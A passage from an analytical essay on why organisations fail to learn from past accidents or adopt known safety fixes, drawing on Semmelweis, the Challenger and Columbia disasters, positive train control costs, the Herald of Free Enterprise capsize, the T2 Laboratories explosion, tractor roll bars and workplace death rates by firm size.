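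The death rate therefore seemed to have fallen from 5.6% to 3.0%. Johannes Klein, Semmelweis's superior, attributed the fall to natural variation. A simple modern test puts the probability of a difference that large arising by chance alone at less than 1 in 10,000, but it assumes that the deaths were independent, and childbed fever came in clusters. In 1841 the monthly death rate in the doctors' clinic had ranged from 0.7% to 22.6%, so a physician who had seen those swings could reasonably dismiss a fall of less than three points.

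Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the monthly figures and found that deaths had already fallen sharply before anyone washed with chlorine. The death rate was 11.3% from July 1840 to October 1846, 4.9% over the next five months, and 18.3% in April 1847. Semmelweis explained that another assistant, who rarely did autopsies, had been in charge during the five good months, and that deaths rose again when he returned to the clinic and the dissecting room. This explanation fits his theory very well, but it might have sounded like an excuse to a sceptic.

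The comparison with the midwives' clinic was much better evidence, because the hospital assigned women to a clinic mainly by the day of the week they arrived. The comparison was imperfect because some healthier women managed to avoid the doctors' clinic, which had a bad reputation in the city. But the gap in death rates between the clinics was wide in 1846 and disappeared in 1848. Semmelweis did not publish the 1848 results until 1861.

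Semmelweis also could not explain how the particles killed. Carl Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, objected that the matter under a doctor's fingernails was too little to kill a patient. That would have been a good argument if the matter were an ordinary poison, but it carried bacteria, which multiply. Louis Pasteur did not grow the responsible bacteria from a patient's blood until 30 years later. The American obstetrician Charles Meigs asked, in a passage quoted in *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)*, why a contagion should attack only women who were pregnant or had just given birth. Kolletschka's death was part of the answer, since it suggested that the disease could enter through any wound.

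Doctors had other reasons to resist. If Semmelweis was right, they had killed thousands of their own patients, and midwives were safer than doctors. Klein was also in a power struggle with younger professors, who used Semmelweis's success against him. Historians disagree about whether Semmelweis himself added to the resistance. Stang and colleagues call his defense of his discovery harsh and offensive, while *Rediscovering Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818-1865)* treats the idea that his character caused the rejection as a recent myth.

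*What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as Assistant* (Jadraque and Carter, 2017) found that mortality in the doctors' clinic stayed close to Semmelweis's average rate after he left in 1849. This contradicts the popular story that the hospital got rid of him, stopped washing and let the deaths return. From April 1849 to the end of 1853, under his successor Carl Braun, the clinic had only 66 more deaths than it would have had at Semmelweis's average rate. If mortality had returned to its 1846 level, which the paper puts at 13.7%, there would have been about 2,200 more. Using the usual 1846 figure of 11.4% gives a number nearer 1,800 and leads to the same conclusion.

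Lynøe and colleagues write that the clinic's staff continued the washing only half-heartedly, citing a death rate of 9.1% in 1854. Jadraque and Carter's account conflicts with this less than it seems to, because their main comparison stops at the end of 1853. Most likely the staff washed fairly carefully for several years and then either lapsed or faced a bad outbreak. By 1858 the rate was back to about 2%.

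Braun listed 30 possible causes of childbed fever and put infection from corpses 28th. Jadraque and Carter argue that he and others could not accept Semmelweis's insistence that decaying matter was the only cause. Yet Braun said that he enforced the washing, and he barred students from examining women on a day when they had touched a corpse. A hospital could therefore adopt the fix even if its professors rejected the theory. Semmelweis might have saved more lives elsewhere if he had asked other clinics to try the washing and count the deaths, and left the cause of the disease for later.

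### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas leak through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had seen damaged O-rings on earlier flights, and NASA kept launching while they worked on a permanent fix.

Two years after the Challenger accident, NASA's safety office issued *Lessons Learned From Challenger* (1988), which includes the warning that "as management systems and key people change the lessons are forgotten".

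In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The damage let hot gas into the wing when the shuttle returned on 1 February, and seven more astronauts died. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about a tenth of the flights for which there was visible evidence. As with the O-rings, each flight that landed safely had made the damage seem more normal.

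The board that investigated Columbia found that NASA had made many of the changes recommended after Challenger and then undone them. The agency cut its safety staff and handed more work to contractors. The inquiry into Challenger had wanted the head of safety at headquarters to be responsible for carrying out safety work, but by 2003 that official only set policy and gave advice. The safety staff relied on funding from the shuttle programme they were supposed to check.

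After Challenger, NASA began to separate familiar problems from unfamiliar ones so that the unfamiliar ones would get more attention. This reform backfired with foam strikes, which happened so often that they counted as familiar. When a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster in October 2002, managers set a deadline for dealing with the problem, then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight.

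Forgetting explains only part of what happened next. Knowledge also got stuck before it reached the senior managers. Engineers who wanted pictures of the wing in orbit had to show that they were a "mandatory" need, which was hard to do without the pictures. When the request was refused, one of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email objecting but did not send it because he did not want to bypass his managers. Other engineers' emails never reached the senior managers, who heard a three-minute version of a 40-minute briefing. Disbelief played a part too, because the senior managers knew that foam had hit the wing but did not believe it could do fatal damage.

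Photographs of the damage to Columbia's wing would not have repaired it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that a second shuttle, Atlantis, might have rescued the crew if NASA had recognised the damage early enough, but the flight would have been difficult and risky. Grounding the shuttles until the foam stayed on would have been a surer remedy.

How much NASA had learned in the first place is also debatable. The historian Alex Roland told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that the agency had responded to Challenger in just the right way and that "their resolve simply eroded", but the board concluded that NASA had never fixed the underlying causes. The evidence that NASA forgot what it had learned is strongest where it made a change and later reversed it, as it did with the safety staff.

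The board did not discover the resemblance between Challenger and Columbia entirely independently. In 1996, the sociologist Diane Vaughan had published a book arguing that NASA had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she also wrote most of the chapter in which the board compared the two accidents. An author with a theory about one accident is likely to notice evidence that fits it in the next. The accidents also differed. Engineers had written increasingly worried memos about the O-rings, and the board found nothing like them for the foam.

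NASA did retain one lesson from 1986. It redesigned the booster joint, and no joint failed like that again before the shuttles retired in 2011. The new joint would work even if everyone at NASA forgot the reason for it, but an independent safety office needs money and support every year, and NASA could weaken it gradually without anything going wrong for a long time.

### How common is each condition?

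No published study appears to have sorted a large number of accidents into these four conditions. The CSB's 90% figure for documented chemical hazards doesn't show whether anyone at the company had read the literature, or what happened to the information if they had.

A study that tried to separate managers who never got a warning from managers who got it but didn't believe it would be hard to do well, because the two cases differ only in what was in the manager's mind. After an accident, a manager facing a lawsuit has good reason to say the warning never arrived, and the engineer who wrote it has equally good reason to say it did. Dated memos and lists of recipients help, but a manager can receive a memo without reading it.

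The answer also depends on which organisation the researcher looks at. The operators in the Three Mile Island control room did not know what Dunn had worked out. Some staff at Babcock & Wilcox did know, but their memos had not led the company to warn the operators. A researcher who allowed only one entry per accident would recommend either better training for operators or better handling of memos, when the plant needed both.

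## When was the fix judged too expensive?

An organisation can accept that a fix works and still decide that it costs too much. Sometimes that decision is right. For decades American railways resisted a braking system that would have prevented many fatal crashes, and their regulator calculated that it would cost about 20 times what it saved. A British ferry company, by contrast, rejected a fix that required only a few warning lights.

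### Fifty years of positive train control

Positive train control (PTC) brakes a train automatically when the driver is about to pass a red signal or take a curve too fast. A computer on the locomotive compares the train's position and speed with limits it receives by radio, and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. It can also stop a train from entering a work zone or running through a switch left in the wrong position.

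Cruder devices that could stop a train date from the early 1920s. *Positive Train Control Systems* (Roskind, 2009), the official cost-benefit analysis by the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), describes how regulators ordered railways to install them on a large part of the network. As passenger traffic declined after the Second World War, regulators let the railways remove many of the devices to save money.

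On 20 August 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The following year the NTSB asked the FRA to study whether it could require automatic train control. The board asked for a binding rule after a collision in 1986 injured 153 people, and in 1990 it put the technology on its first list of most wanted safety improvements. By then some railways were experimenting with it, including Burlington Northern, which ran a system on 250 miles of track in Minnesota from 1987 to 1993. The tests went well, but the technology was immature and expensive, according to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013), and the railway never extended it.

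In January 2005, a freight train ran through a wrongly set switch at Graniteville, South Carolina, and hit another train. Chlorine escaped from a tank car and killed nine people. On 12 September 2008, a commuter train driver who was texting passed a red signal in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25. Less than five weeks later, a law took effect that gave the railways until the end of 2015 to install positive train control (PTC) on main lines that carried passengers or certain toxic materials.

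Most railways could not install positive train control (PTC) in time. At the end of 2012, less than 1% of the locomotives that needed PTC were fully equipped, and suppliers were still developing many of the components. Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed railways to apply for up to two more years. The last railways finished in December 2020.

By January 2021 the NTSB had investigated 154 accidents that it said PTC could have prevented, according to the Belfer Center's *Positive Train Control*. These accidents killed 305 people and injured 6,883. The list understates the problem because it leaves out collisions that the board did not investigate. But it also goes back to 1969, long before anyone had built a modern PTC system. The only known fixes for the earliest accidents were cruder train stops, which would have prevented some of them but perhaps not all.

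### What each life would cost

The Federal Railroad Administration estimated that positive train control would cost $13.2 billion over 20 years and bring safety benefits worth $674 million, discounting future sums at 3% a year. At a 7% discount rate, the figures were $9.5 billion and $440 million. The costs were 20 to 22 times the benefits, and even the agency's lowest cost estimate was about 14 times the benefits. Maintenance made up nearly two-thirds of the total cost at the 3% rate, and it may also be the larger expense for some AI safeguards.

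To estimate the benefits of PTC, the FRA assumed it would prevent 80% of the relevant accidents that other measures did not, according to *Preventing a Regulatory Train Wreck* (Ellig and Horney, 2016). It valued each death avoided at the Department of Transportation's standard figure, which was $5.8 million for another rail safety rule that autumn (Ryan, 2009, *Benefits edge cost for rail safety program*). Economists derive such figures from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $58 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $5.8 million to prevent one death.

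Only a much higher value of a life would have made PTC's benefits match its costs. If the FRA used $5.8 million here too, it would have had to raise that figure to about $275 million, or to about $160 million if the value of injuries had risen in proportion.

The table divides the annual cost of about $883 million by the number of deaths avoided. It has four versions because the sources give different figures for that number.

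| Deaths avoided per year | Where the number comes from | Cost per death avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | FRA's estimate of benefits, at $5.8 million per life | $280 million |
| 6 | NTSB's 305 deaths, spread over 51 years | $150 million |
| 7 | A Senate committee's report on the 2008 bill | $130 million |
| 10 | All deaths in train accidents, 2003–2012 average | $90 million |

The last row is close to a best case for PTC, because it assumes that PTC would prevent every death in a train accident, whatever the cause. It excludes people hit at road crossings or while trespassing, whom PTC does not protect. The table attributes the whole cost to preventing deaths, but subtracting the value of the injuries, damage and delays avoided would lower the figures by only about 3%.

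GAO reviewed the FRA's analysis and agreed that the costs probably exceeded the benefits, but had little confidence in the exact amounts. Some of the data were ten years old. The FRA had used its own judgement to estimate how well PTC would work, since nobody had yet run a complete system. At least one error made PTC look too cheap. The FRA expected buying and installing the equipment to cost about $5.5 billion, but by 2015 the railways expected to spend more than $12.5 billion.

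The FRA may also have underestimated the chance of a catastrophe, such as a chlorine leak in the middle of a city. For its benefits to match its costs, though, PTC would have to prevent about 144 more deaths a year than the FRA assumed. That is equivalent to one accident every decade that kills more than 1,400 people, whereas the chlorine leak at Graniteville killed nine.

### The railways' case for spending the money elsewhere

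In 2010 the Association of American Railroads, the freight railways' trade group, filed an analysis in which the consultancy Oliver Wyman argued that paying for positive train control (PTC) could leave the railways with less money for other safety technologies (Progressive Railroading, 2010).

Accident figures suggest that other measures could save more lives than PTC. In *The economics of railway safety*, Evans (2013) reports that only about 3% of US railway deaths from 2000 to 2009, excluding trespassers, happened in collisions and derailments away from road crossings. Crossings accounted for 89%, or about 350 deaths a year. PTC could plausibly save at most ten lives a year. A crossing programme with the same budget of $883 million a year would match that if it prevented only 3% of crossing deaths. It is hard to believe that it would not, though Evans found few published cost-benefit studies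 of crossings that could confirm this.

Railways had also made collisions much rarer by other means. Main-line collisions fell from 244 in 1975 to 79 in 2005 and 19 in 2015 (DiVito, 2021, *Railroads dramatically reduced collisions in decades leading up to PTC implementation*). The FRA's head credited better training and more disciplined operations, among other changes. PTC can't explain much of this fall because few trains had it. The decline also left fewer accidents for PTC to prevent, which made it harder to justify on safety grounds even as the technology matured.

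But the railways did not have to spend the money they saved by forgoing PTC on crossings. The trade group favored other technologies partly because they might bring greater commercial benefits. By its count, freight railways were also investing more than $20 billion of their own revenue each year, so PTC would have left less money for other projects but not necessarily ended them. The case against PTC is therefore stronger as advice to Congress, which could have required something more useful, than as a prediction of what the railways would have done on their own.

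Congress does not seem to have considered the alternatives. Ellig and Horney, writing for a research centre that is often critical of regulation, looked at six hearings held before the law passed. Only one FRA witness mentioned the agency's 2004 study, which had found that the safety benefits were far smaller than the costs. Once the law passed, the FRA had to issue the rule whatever its economists concluded.

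### The NTSB's reply

Jennifer Homendy, then a member of the National Transportation Safety Board, accepted in 2019 that positive train control was expensive. "But in our view," she told CNN, "there's a greater cost to losing a life."

This does not answer the economists' objection, because they had already counted the lives that positive train control (PTC) would save. Money spent on PTC can't be used to make rail crossings safer, and people die there too. The National Transportation Safety Board doesn't have to weigh the costs of its recommendations against their benefits, so it will tend to recommend every measure that would have prevented an accident.

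*Implement Positive Train Control in 2015* (NTSB, 2015) makes a better argument for positive train control (PTC), which is that drivers will go on making mistakes however well railways train them. In December 2013, a commuter train driver in the Bronx fell asleep, which no rule about phones or signals would have prevented, and his train entered a 30 mph curve at 82 mph. Four people died. This is a good reason to think that PTC prevents accidents that training can't, but it doesn't show whether those accidents are common enough to justify the price.

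Voters may also care more about a passenger killed by a train driver's mistake than about a motorist killed at a crossing, who may have taken a risk. Evans found that governments outside the United States had also faced strong legal and political pressure to adopt train protection systems whose safety benefits were well below their costs.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water poured onto the vehicle deck and the ship capsized. The official death toll is 193, according to the Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*.

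The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. Nobody told the captain, who assumed, as was usual, that the doors were shut unless he heard otherwise. The company's standing orders did not mention opening or closing the doors, according to the UK P&I Club's *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise*.

Captains in the fleet had asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed. The Los Angeles Times' *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line's 'Sloppiness'* quotes one manager's reply: "Nice, but don't we pay someone to do this?" The official inquiry under Mr Justice Sheen also heard that another manager had asked whether the captains needed an indicator to show that the crewman was awake and sober.

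The lights required little more than a switch at each door, some wiring and a lamp, a trivial expense for a company that ran passenger ferries. The managers thought the lights were unnecessary because closing the doors was already somebody's job, and they did not complain about the price in their replies. A railway could also call PTC unnecessary because it already pays drivers to stop at red signals. Both devices matter only when the person responsible fails, so their value depends on how often that happens and how much harm follows.

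The company's ferries had already sailed with bow or stern doors open at least five times. Crews reported some of these incidents to management, which did not warn the captains of the other ships.

Door indicator lights on the bridge would very probably have prevented the disaster, since the ship sailed only because nobody there knew the doors were open. A bulb can fail, or a busy captain may not look at it, but that would have had to happen on the same evening that the crewman overslept.

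The government saw no need for further study of the lights. On the day Sheen delivered the findings, the transport secretary, Paul Channon, told Parliament that the government would make door lights and cameras compulsory on all such ferries using British ports (Hansard, 1987). For changes to the ships' design, he instead offered another £1 million for research into making the ships more stable, including the effect of barriers across the vehicle deck.

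### Price, payer and rarity

Price is enough to explain why the railways refused PTC, but it explains almost nothing about the ferry. Even a railway that had to pay the full value of every death, injury and wrecked locomotive would not spend $883 million a year to avoid $45 million of harm.

A fix can also go unused when one party would pay for it and another suffers the harm. If a device costs $50 million and prevents $100 million of harm, of which $30 million would fall on the operator, society would gain $50 million but the operator would lose $20 million by installing it. The FRA estimated that deaths and injuries made up about 70% of the harm that PTC would prevent. Railways pay for those deaths and injuries only as far as courts, insurers or unions make them. A farmer who goes without a roll bar on a tractor mostly risks his own life, but some of the victims at Graniteville had no dealings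 with the railway.

The people at risk may not be customers of the company that decides whether to pay for a fix. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, runs many of its trains on track that other railways own. NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* describes how little influence Amtrak has over safety measures on those lines, so its passengers' safety depends on what a freight company is willing to spend.

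The gains from a fix can be split in the same way. The FRA thought PTC might eventually help railways run trains more efficiently and attract freight from the roads, with benefits of $6.3 billion to $14.1 billion over 20 years. In its 2004 study, it assumed that competition would force railways to pass on 80% of any productivity gains to their customers. If both estimates were right, PTC could have nearly paid for itself for the country as a whole while losing money for the railways. But GAO doubted the larger estimate, partly because it was based on a more ambitious type of PTC than most railways were installing.

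The company that ran the Herald had a financial reason to want the lights even if it cared nothing for its passengers, because the ship it lost was worth far more than a set of lights. But the managers who rejected them worked ashore, and the penalties afterwards fell mainly on the crew. The inquiry blamed the company at every level of management, but it suspended only the captain's and chief officer's certificates and concluded that nobody had broken a specific law. John Prescott, an opposition MP, complained that companies had got off "scot-free". Channon promised to make sailing with the doors open a crime.

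When disasters are rare, it is hard to learn from experience that a fix is worth having. If a company has a 1% chance of a disaster each year, a manager who refuses the fix and stays for ten years has a 90% chance of never seeing one. A manager who pays for the fix will probably never see one either, and so will see the expense but no benefit. Near misses can make this worse if people treat them as proof of safety, as NASA did with the foam. If each sailing with open doors had a 1 in 20 chance of ending in a capsize, all five earlier sailings would still have ended safely 77% of the time. But if a capsize kills 193 people, that risk amounts to almost ten expected deaths per sailing.

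### Telling a reasonable refusal from a negligent one

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence in a case about a barge that broke loose. Under the test, a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss the accident would cause.

Suppose a ferry had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a capsize that would kill 193 people, and that lights would prevent it. At the American value of $5.8 million per life, the lights would be worth up to $1.1 million a year. With a tenth of that value and a tenth of the risk, they would still be worth $11,000 a year. The managers did not need precise figures to see that the request deserved a serious answer. For PTC, the cost was about 20 times the expected loss, and no reasonable adjustment to the figures reverses that result.

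Hand's test must use the probability that people could have estimated before the accident, so an investigator should look for records from the time of the decision. Before Chatsworth, the FRA had published unfavourable estimates of PTC's safety value in 1994, 1999 and 2004. The ferry managers had reports of ships sailing with open doors and answered a safety request with a joke. A refusal is easier to defend if the company estimated the risk, counted harm to outsiders as well as to itself, and reconsidered when the price fell or a near miss occurred.

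It also matters whether the company rejected the fix everywhere or only where it was poor value. Evans points out that a safety device may be worth its cost on busy or fast lines but not on others. The FRA's 20-to-1 ratio is an average over the whole network that the law covered, so it does not justify a railway's refusal of PTC on its most dangerous commuter line without checking that line's figures.

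Even a company with good reason to refuse or postpone an expensive fix may be negligent if it ignores a cheap substitute. In December 2017 Amtrak began running trains on a rebuilt route near DuPont, Washington, before positive train control (PTC) was ready there. The speed limit dropped from 79 mph to 30 mph at one curve, and the local transit agency, Sound Transit, had already identified PTC as the way to deal with the danger there. On the first day, a train took the curve far too fast and derailed, killing three passengers. Amtrak had planned to make crews warn each other as they approached the curve, but not until January. It could have introduced the warnings before opening the route or waited for PTC. The cost of equipping the national network with PTC did not justify opening the route without either precaution.

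## Are small firms more likely to go without known fixes?

Workers at small workplaces die in accidents more often than workers at large ones. Small firms may do more dangerous work, so the difference alone doesn't show that they neglect known fixes. Some small workplaces also belong to large companies, which can own hundreds of small depots.

### Deaths and injuries by size of workplace

*산재예방 중장기 전략과 패러다임 전환* (박, 2025), a Korean article on preventing workplace accidents, reports that accidents in 2023 killed 637 of the 12.3 million workers at workplaces with fewer than 50 staff, or 0.52 per 10,000. Accidents killed 175 of the 8.3 million workers at larger workplaces, which works out to 0.21 per 10,000, so workers at the smaller workplaces were about two and a half times as likely to die. At workplaces with fewer than five staff, the rate was 0.80 per 10,000.

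In 1998, the two groups had almost equal numbers of deaths, 828 and 834. Deaths have since fallen by 79% at the larger workplaces but only 23% at the smaller ones. The real difference is probably smaller, because the insurance scheme behind these figures did not cover all of the smallest workplaces until 2000. 박 also describes how large companies pass dangerous jobs to subcontractors, which moves deaths from the larger workplaces' count to the smaller ones' without making anyone safer.

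The latest Korean figures cover only deaths in which employers had broken safety law, a narrower count explained in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Uptick in workplace fatalities wrongfoots Lee's 'war on industrial accidents'* (2025). Of the 253 such deaths in the first half of 2026, 146 happened at workplaces with fewer than 50 staff or on small construction sites, according to Asia Business Daily's *253 Workers Died in Industrial Accidents in the First Half* (2026).

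American figures for nonfatal injuries and illnesses show the opposite pattern. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfatal occupational injury and illness rates by establishment size* (2025) gives 1.0 cases per 100 full-time workers in 2023 at workplaces with up to ten staff, 3.1 at those with 50 to 249, and 2.7 at those with 1,000 or more. The industries that small firms work in do not explain this, because the rate also rises from 2.5 at the smallest workplaces to 5.4 at the largest within farming, forestry and fishing, and from 1.1 to 4.5 within health care.

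An older analysis, *establishment size and risk of occupational injury*, found that worker characteristics, kinds of injury and staff turnover did not explain why small firms have lower recorded injury rates. The likeliest remaining explanation is that small employers record a smaller share of their injuries. Death rates are the better guide to risk because a death is much harder to leave unrecorded than a sprained wrist.

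### Small sites and small firms

In *Are Small Businesses Riskier Than Larger Ones?*, Mendeloff, Nelson and colleagues (2006) separated the size of the site from the size of the firm that owned it. They used 17,481 deaths that OSHA, the American workplace regulator, investigated between 1992 and 2001. The table gives some of their death rates per 100,000 manufacturing workers.

| Workers at the site | Firm of 1–19 | Firm of 20–49 | Firm of 50–99 | Firm of 500–999 | Firm of 1,000 or more |
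|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 3.4 | 21.7 | 24.3 | 21.4 | 8.2 |
| 20–49 | – | 2.3 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 or more | – | – | – | – | 1.1 |

Small sites belonging to medium-sized firms were the most dangerous. Small independent firms were much safer, possibly because the owner was usually there, but their death rate was still three times that of the largest plants. The very high figures in the first row may be partly an artefact of how inspectors recorded sites. If an inspector recorded a crew of eight working away from the main plant as a site of eight, a death in that crew would be counted under small sites, while the employment figures would still count the crew at the main plant.

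Most of the deaths involved serious breaches of safety rules, and the proportion was similar at sites of every size. Mendeloff and colleagues conclude that poorer compliance explains most of the difference in death rates, which is true of the absolute difference but not of the ratio. Suppose breaches caused 60% of deaths everywhere. Without them, the rate would fall from 3.4 to about 1.4 at the small independent firms and from 1.1 to about 0.4 at the largest plants. The gap would be much narrower, but the small firms' rate would still be about three times as high. Something other than breaches must also differ, probably the work itself.

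In construction, it is hard to separate the effect of a firm's size from the effect of the jobs its workers do. Injuries appear to become rarer as building firms get larger in figures from Canada, Italy and South Korea, but not in European and Danish figures, according to *Enterprise size and risk of hospital treated injuries among manual construction workers* (Pedersen, Hannerz and colleagues, 2011). None of these comparisons allowed for the kinds of job in each firm, and large builders employ a larger share of office staff. If manual workers faced the same risk everywhere and office workers faced none, a firm with 90% manual workers would have nearly twice the injury rate of one with 50%, even if both took the same precautions.

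### The explosion at T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, had 12 staff. Its owners, a chemist and a chemical engineer, had no experience with reactive chemical processes when they decided to make a petrol additive called MCMT. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) describes what went wrong.

The first step of the process combined molten sodium with an organic liquid and gave off heat. Operators controlled the temperature by letting city water into a jacket around the reactor, where it boiled away. The cooling system had no backup, so one stuck valve or blocked pipe could disable it, and T2 repaired its parts only when they broke. On 19 December 2007, during the 175th batch, an operator reported a cooling problem. Ten minutes later the reactor exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed four people,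 including one of the owners, and injured 32 others, including 28 who worked at neighbouring businesses.

Above about 390°F, the sodium also reacted with the solvent, much more violently than in the intended reaction. The owners probably did not know this. The chemist had run about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor but reported that none had gone above 380°F. When the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had a laboratory heat the same recipe in a sealed test cell, the second reaction occurred and burst the cell.

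The Board found no published warning about this particular hazard. T2 had worked from old patents, which describe how to make a chemical but generally not how the process can go wrong. The known fix was therefore the general practice of testing a new process for runaway reactions before scaling it up, and free guides already described how to do this. A consultant had also told T2 to do a systematic hazard study, but investigators found no evidence that it did.

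The owners also had warnings from their own plant. Three of the first ten batches overheated unexpectedly, and one of those went out of control. Each time, the owners adjusted the recipe and carried on, and in 2005 they made the batches a third larger.

T2 was short of money and had bought a second-hand reactor, but at least one remedy would have cost little. The reactor had a rupture disk, a plate designed to burst and release pressure, set at 400 pounds per square inch. A disk set at 75 would probably have relieved the pressure from the first reaction before the second began. Later steps in the same reactor might have needed a higher setting, which could have complicated the change. But the owners had no reason to consider a lower setting, because they had not done the test.

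The education of T2's owners had not prepared them either. In a 2006 survey of 180 American chemical engineering departments, only 11% required students to study process safety. A large company can make up for that by employing a specialist, but T2's owners would first have had to realise they needed one.

### What the Board learned from other chemical companies

In its 2002 study of reactive chemicals, the source of the 90% figure for documented hazards, CSB also asked companies how they managed reactive hazards. Nine companies responded, and investigators visited five sites. All nine were volunteers, and trade and professional bodies had suggested candidates that already had safety programmes, so CSB thought they were probably among the industry's better performers. CSB concluded that the survey could not show whether small companies behaved differently from large ones.

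A separate survey by a trade association with many small and medium-sized members hints that small firms may be less likely to use reactivity test data. Eight of its ten respondents had fewer than 100 employees, and only two of the ten used such data to identify hazards. In the Board's survey, seven of the nine companies carried out reactivity tests or paid a laboratory to do so. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time. But the two surveys asked different questions, the Board's nine companies included small ones, and only ten of the association's 300 members replied.

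The site visits are more informative about how a small company can cope. One visit was to a small contract manufacturer with very few safety staff. It asked customers to supply test results with each order, requested more if they were inadequate, and considered the hazards before deciding whether to accept the work. It also applied federal safety rules to processes too small for the rules to cover. The company was no more able than T2 to investigate every reaction itself, but its managers knew what information to ask customers for.

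The largest testing programme belonged to a diversified chemical company with more than 60,000 test results on file and 22 years of incident records. Even there, staff attributed 80% of incidents to chemistry that was already known, and the last incident involving unknown chemistry had happened six years earlier. The company's small sites had little or no testing capacity and relied on its technical centres, which an independent firm does not have. HarsNet, a European project, considered this kind of testing too complex for most small and medium-sized companies and set out to give them a simpler method.

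### Roll bars on tractors

T2's owners lacked knowledge that other chemists had, but ignorance is not the main obstacle to fitting roll bars on tractors. Farmers generally know that tractors can overturn and that a roll bar would protect them. *The Italian National Surveillance System for Occupational Injuries* attributes 15.9% of 4,874 workplace deaths in Italy from 2002 to 2016 to vehicles of all kinds that left their route and overturned.

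A tractor can tip over backwards in less than two seconds, too fast for most drivers to jump clear. A roll bar is a strong steel frame that usually stops the tractor after a quarter turn and leaves a space in which the driver can survive. The seat belt keeps the driver inside that space. Roll bars are usually estimated to prevent about 99% of deaths in overturns when the driver wears a belt, but only about 70% otherwise, because an unbelted driver may fall out and end up under the frame.

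Sweden made roll bars or protective cabs compulsory on new tractors in 1959. It later extended the rule to older tractors, starting with those that employees drove, and by the early 1980s the rule covered nearly all tractors. In the late 1950s, overturns killed more than ten people a year per 100,000 tractors. By about 1990 the rate was below 0.5, and more than 90% of tractors had protection.

We can use the formula from the first section to check how much of this fall was due to the roll bars. If 93% of tractors had a device that was 99% effective, deaths would be about 92% lower than with no protection. The actual fall was at least 95%, so roll bars could account for nearly all of it. The remaining unprotected tractors were presumably old machines that did little work, which would help explain the rest. A device that was only 70% effective would have cut deaths by 65%, but many Swedish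 tractors had enclosed cabs, which can hold a driver in even without a belt.

The United States relied much more on persuasion. A federal rule from the mid-1970s required roll bars on new tractors driven by employees, but it did not cover farmers who worked alone or with their families. Congress also barred OSHA from enforcing its rules on most farms with ten or fewer workers. Manufacturers began fitting roll bars to nearly all new tractors in the mid-1980s, but tractors last for decades, and in the mid-2000s only about half of the tractors on American farms had roll bars.

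Tractor overturns killed about 1,400 American farm workers between 1992 and 2005, or roughly 100 a year. With more than four million tractors in use, that is a little over two deaths per 100,000 tractors, at least four times the Swedish rate. Sweden's farms, terrain and tractors differ from America's, so the law may not explain the whole gap. The fall in Sweden's own rate is better evidence of the law's effect.

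With roll bars on half of tractors, the preventable share would be 98% if every driver who had one wore a seat belt, but 54% if none did. A survey that counted only roll bars would therefore miss much of the problem.

Farmers who had not fitted roll bars gave several reasons. A kit for an old tractor often cost around $1,000, not including installation, and finding one for a model that had been out of production for 30 years took time. Some needed to drive into low barns or under orchard branches, where a fixed frame would not fit, although folding ones existed. Many had driven the same tractor for most of their lives without an accident and trusted their skill.

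That experience is weaker evidence than it feels. If roll bars prevent 90% of overturn deaths and half of tractors have them, the American death rate implies that driving a tractor without one carries a risk of about 4 in 100,000 a year of dying in an overturn. At that risk, 99.8% of farmers could drive an unprotected tractor for 40 years without dying this way. But if a life is valued at $5.8 million, the figure American transport officials used, a roll bar would be worth about $200 a year and would repay a cost of $1,200 in six years. A farmer may be reasonable to refuse one for an old tractor used twice a year, but probably not for a tractor that works on steep ground every week.

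New York began a rebate scheme in 2006 that paid 70% of the cost of a tractor roll bar, up to a limit, and ran a telephone line to help farmers find the right kit. Farmers fitted well over a thousand roll bars through the scheme in about a decade, but the state had tens of thousands of unprotected tractors. Many of the farmers who took part would probably have put it off without the money and help.

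The Australian state of Victoria had much more success in the late 1990s, when it offered a modest rebate and made roll bars compulsory. The share of tractors without roll bars fell from about a quarter to less than a tenth. The two schemes are not a controlled comparison, but they suggest that a subsidy works better when farmers also expect the authorities to enforce a deadline.

Small firms do not always want help, even when it is free. 박 writes that many Korean firms have never heard of the government's safety programmes, and that most of those that have would rather have neither the support nor the interference. Korea has 2.9 million workplaces with fewer than 50 staff. The programmes reach only a small fraction of them, and officials who try to reach more give each one less help.

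The Korean labour ministry (고용노동부) is more optimistic. It reports in *산업재해 감축효과 확실한 맞춤형 컨설팅으로 작은 사업장 안전격차 해소를 지원합니다* (2026) that deaths fell by 70.4% and serious injuries by 35.1% at 42,906 workplaces after safety consultants visited. But the ministry only compared the year before with the year after. A workplace is more likely to ask for a consultant after a death, and a second death the next year is unlikely whether or not the consultant helps. Without comparing them to similar workplaces that had no visit, we can't tell how much of the fall was due to the advice.

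### Computer security at small companies

Evidence on computer security has the same weakness as the injury figures. In the British government's 2025 survey, 43% of all businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous year, compared with 67% of medium-sized businesses and 74% of large ones. Large companies are more attractive targets and have more staff for criminals to deceive, but they also have people and software looking for intrusions. A small firm without either may not notice a break-in.

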